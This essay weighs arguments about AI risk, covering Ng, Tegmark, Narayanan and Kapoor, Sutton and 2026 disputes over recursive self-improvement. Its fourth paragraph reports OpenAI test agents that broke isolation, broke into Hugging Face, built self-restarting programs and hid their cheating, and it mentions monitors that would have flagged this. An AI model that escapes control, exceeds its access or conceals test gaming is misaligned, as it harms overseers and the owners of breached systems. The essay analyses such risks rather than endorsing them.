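Andrew Ng has often compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes the fullest version, from 2015. Ng said that people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and then die of its pollution, but that it was "just not productive" to work on the problem yet. He thought AI that turned evil might likewise be hundreds or thousands of years away. According to Fortune (2016), he did not object to others forming committees to study the risk, but he did not want to sit on one.

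Whether it is too early to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the machines arrive. The table subtracts three possible preparation times from the three illustrative dates for self-reproducing industry, 2032, 2046 and 2090, to give the latest year in which work could begin:

| Preparation takes | If it arrives in 2032 | If it arrives in 2046 | If it arrives in 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
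| 10 years | 2022 | 2036 | 2080 |
| 30 years | 2002 | 2016 | 2060 |
| 60 years | 1972 | 1986 | 2030 |

Nobody would need to start preparing for a long time if Ng's original estimate of hundreds of years is right. If the middle date is right, people who needed 30 years to prepare should have started in 2016. Nobody knows how long preparation would take, but it could be long, since researchers still have no way to guarantee that a self-improving AI would keep its goals.

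In February 2026 Ng said that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, from learning to drive a truck to writing a PhD thesis, was "many decades away", according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. He may still think that AI turning evil, a different event, is centuries off. But if human-level AI were 50 years away and preparing for it took 40, work would have to begin by 2036.

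Ng's claim that nobody can work on the problem productively has also become harder to defend, because researchers now have real failures to study and at least one defence to improve. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages during a security test. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and built programs that restarted themselves when deleted. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's newsletter The Batch, reports that the agents were trying to hide their cheating on the test. It also reports that, according to OpenAI, monitors that track a model's reasoning would have flagged the break-in more than a day in advance, but the company had not been using them on those tests.

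Ng draws a different lesson from the incident. In October he called such failures "engineering problems to be solved" and compared AI to aviation, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). Nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly, but engineers made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults.

*Tegmark's Book of Foom* quotes Tegmark's answer that people can learn from mistakes only while the mistakes are survivable. People invented fire and, after many accidents, the fire extinguisher. With a powerful enough technology, a single accident could outweigh all the benefits, so he thinks safety research has to come first, as it does for nuclear reactors but not for mousetraps. Hanson thinks nuclear power is a bad example, because excessive caution has arguably killed it. He is right that caution can do harm, but this doesn't show that every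 accident will be small enough to learn from.

Ng's method should work reasonably well while people make the chips, own the buildings and can cut off the power, because they can stop a faulty system and repair it. Machines that met the building condition for Life 3.0 could keep running without people's help. People might then have no way to stop and repair them, so they would need to find the worst faults before machines reached that point.

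Ng's other argument is that the danger is extremely unlikely. In Constantin (2026), *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, The Next Web recalls that he told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he thought there was a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Suppose someone is 99.9 per cent sure that Ng is right and gives the remaining 0.1 per cent to Hubinger's view, taken as exactly 10 per cent. Their overall estimate is about:

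0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

That is a thousand times Ng's figure of one in 10 million. A person can hold a probability that low only if they are almost completely certain that everyone more worried is wrong. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* objects that the risk is unquantifiable and that estimates like Hubinger's are guesswork. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to Ng's estimate.

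Ng also thinks companies encourage these fears to get publicity, impress investors and persuade governments to block free competing models. Big Technology replies that the warnings are terrible marketing, because they could lead politicians to halt data centres just when the companies need to grow. It adds that speaking out can be good for a whistleblower's career. Companies and their critics can both gain from a true warning, so their motives don't help much in judging the risk.

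### Attention to present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to building human-level AI. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they trace the goal to a group of ideologies that promise a technological utopia and, they think, have roots in eugenics. They argue that companies use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for what their systems do now, including harming marginalised groups and concentrating power. They prefer systems built for a definite purpose, which can be tested for safety.

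Many others have made the narrower complaint that future dangers get too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since John McCarthy coined it for a grant proposal, and that the idea has influenced how people allocate resources ever since.

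The complaint contains two claims: that hearing about extinction makes people worry less about present harms, and that it takes money and political effort away from addressing those harms. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

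In each of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so only the content would differ. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

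The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the ratings. If such stories distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers for those harms would be negative:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
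| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing many hypotheses, and some would probably have seemed true by chance.

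Only one of the seven results for immediate harms is negative. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment did not replicate this fall. Calculated from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change is about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, though a small distraction effect is still possible.

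In the third experiment, all the groups also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened. Gilardi concluded that public debate should not be "either-or", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

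These experiments cannot test the claim about money and politics. A person can worry about two things at once, but foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time. The participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, while critics are concerned about years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about supporting AI policies and signing a petition, but their article's main text does not report the results. Even if it did, signatures would be little evidence of how governments divide their budgets. To test the claim, researchers would have to track grants, legislation and news coverage over several years.

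The European Union's AI Act is slight evidence that lawmakers can deal with both present harms and longer-term risks. Constantin points out that a single paragraph of the Act lists disinformation and major accidents alongside loss of control and models that copy themselves. The two categories have also begun to overlap, since an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers has escaped its developers' control and is already causing harm.

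Even if talk of the distant future did divert money, that would be an argument about how to spend it, not evidence that Life 3.0 is unimportant. Gebru and Torres want companies to stop trying to build human-level AI, a stronger demand than most people who worry about extinction make.

### Institutions and the pace of change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful technologies change society slowly because people have to reorganise their work around them. One of their examples is electricity, which took about 40 years to raise productivity noticeably. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory, including its layout and how they organised workers.

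Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" doesn't mean its effects will be minor. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that acts by itself, beyond human control. That idea is close to Tegmark's Life 3.0, so they disagree with him about what AI will become as well as how fast it will spread.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were conceding more about AI's abilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. If AI found new drugs much faster, for example, patients would still have to wait years for clinical trials.

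They want to reduce those obstacles. They ask how regulators could speed up drug testing, and criticise people who protect existing institutions for their own sake. They also doubt that AI can yet do research that has no clear test of success. In their first trial of such research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

The argument is convincing for AI that people have to adopt. A hospital can leave a program unused, and a company that installs one may take years to benefit from it. But a lineage of machines that built its own factories would not need anyone to adopt it, because each factory's output would go into building the next.

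At first, such machines would still need land, electricity, imported chips and official permission. Suppose a robot-run plant takes six months to build a copy of itself, and every round of building has to wait 18 months for approval. The number of plants then doubles every two years. Starting from one plant:

| | Doubling time | Plants after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needed | 24 months | 32 |
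| Approval needed, robots build ten times as fast | 18.6 months | About 87 |
| No approval needed | 6 months | About a million |

Making the robots ten times faster adds about 55 plants, while removing the approval requirement adds about a million. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions matter more than capability, as long as people can enforce the rules. This would no longer hold if a government waived the rules to get ahead of a rival, or if the machines became able to ignore them.

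Their argument is therefore weakest for full Life 3.0 and strongest for the years before it, when people could still decide whether to allow it. That makes those years more important, because people can influence a process that is slow and that they can stop. Kapoor and his colleagues seem to agree in practice, since they have founded an organisation to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and help society prepare.

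*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. They probably would, but that isn't evidence against the essay, just as the companies' motives aren't evidence against the warnings.

### Machine successors

Larry Page's view goes further than any of these, because he would welcome machines that outgrew humanity. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes hearing Page argue this with Elon Musk at a party. Page thought that if life was to spread through the galaxy, as he believed it should, it would have to be digital, and he worried that fear of AI would delay this. When Musk asked how he could be sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about, Page accused him of being "specieist", meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon instead of carbon.

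Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, has given a more systematic argument. He set it out in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
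3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.
5. So power will pass to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced.

Sutton also thinks people should view this positively. He describes it as a change from replication to design. Living things can make more of themselves without understanding how they work, while people will understand the minds they design and be able to change them. This closely resembles Tegmark's third stage. Sutton thinks people can choose to regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

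The fourth statement is the most doubtful, since the most intelligent people rarely have the most power. It is more plausible for larger differences in intelligence, such as the one between humans and chimpanzees. But even if all five statements are true, they show only that succession will happen, not that it will be good. When and how it happens would still matter, just as people care a great deal about when and how they die even though death is inevitable.

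Hanson compares machine successors to ordinary children. Tegmark had written that parents may be proud of a child who is smarter than they are, even if they will not live to see all that the child achieves. Tegmark then asked how people could know that machines had adopted human values and were not just pretending. Hanson answered that his own children had given him no such assurance. He thinks Tegmark is asking for a kind of control over descendants that our ancestors never had over us.

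The comparison is a good reason not to demand that the future share all our values, but it is less reassuring about machines. Parents know roughly what to expect because billions of children have already grown up, with much the same needs and feelings as their parents, but nobody has comparable experience with self-designing machines. Children also usually inherit the world when their parents no longer need it. Tegmark notes that machines as descendants differ from machines as conquerors only in how they treat the last generations of humans, and those generations might include the eight billion people now alive.

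Tegmark's deeper worry is that the machines might feel nothing. He argues in the book that happiness, beauty and purpose exist only because someone experiences them. If unfeeling machines replaced people, he thinks the universe would be a waste of space, even if they filled the galaxy with brilliant engineering. Page's charge of prejudice doesn't address this worry, because Tegmark doesn't object to silicon itself and would presumably accept silicon successors that could enjoy their lives.

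Some philosophers deny that value requires experience. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. On that view, an unconscious civilisation that proved theorems and built cathedrals might still have value. But few people would consider it an adequate replacement for everyone who might have lived instead.

Since nobody can yet tell whether a machine is conscious, the practical question is whether to wait. Suppose the successors could flourish for a billion years, and that researchers needed a thousand years to find out whether they would feel anything. The wait would cost:

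1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = one millionth of that time

It would then be worth waiting if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that the machines would feel nothing, provided that research could settle the question and people would act on the answer. Page could reply that a war or a pandemic might end civilisation during the delay, before it had produced any successors. That risk is real and is a reason to keep the wait short, but it doesn't justify handing over the future before anyone knows whether the machines can enjoy it.

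### The stakes in 2026

In September 2026, Anthony Aguirre told the Associated Press that letting AI improve itself with full autonomy was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and runs the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In the interview, carried in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he stressed that such a process speeds up, and he thought Anthropic's figures showed it getting closer to full autonomy.

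John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, took a calmer view in the same article. For years, developers have used older models to help write the code for new ones, and he said that attempts to have models train and improve other models had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. He and Aguirre are mostly talking about different things, because people are in charge in Thickstun's examples, while Aguirre is judging a process that no longer needs them.

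Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly agrees with Aguirre on that point. In November he accepted that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement and said he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another with full autonomy. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, he did not say where the limit should be. Meanwhile, his company told investors that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next.

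Amodei was responding to a dispute about whether people should hand decisions to machines at all. Earlier that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Three days later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believed humanity would and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. The report relied on unnamed sources. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises it and notes that Anthropic disputed it.

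Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his argument that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, even if autocracy made faster and better decisions than democracy, as its supporters have claimed for thousands of years. He wrote that the same applies to government by AI, but not to letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

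His earlier remarks were less clear. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would give orders to humans and other AI systems. In February 2026, according to The Straits Times, he said people would want to hand control to AI where lives or safety were at stake. The second remark fits his distinction, since a machine could perform surgery without running the hospital. The first is harder to reconcile with it, although he was predicting that AI would lead, not necessarily endorsing it.

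The distinction between tasks and government is useful but hard to apply when the task is designing the next machine. Choosing a training method, approving a chip layout and deciding where to build a factory are all tasks, and a company could reasonably give each one to AI. If it gave them all to AI, people might still set the official goal while machines made nearly every choice about what their successors would be like. Neither Amodei nor his rivals have said how many of those choices people need to keep.
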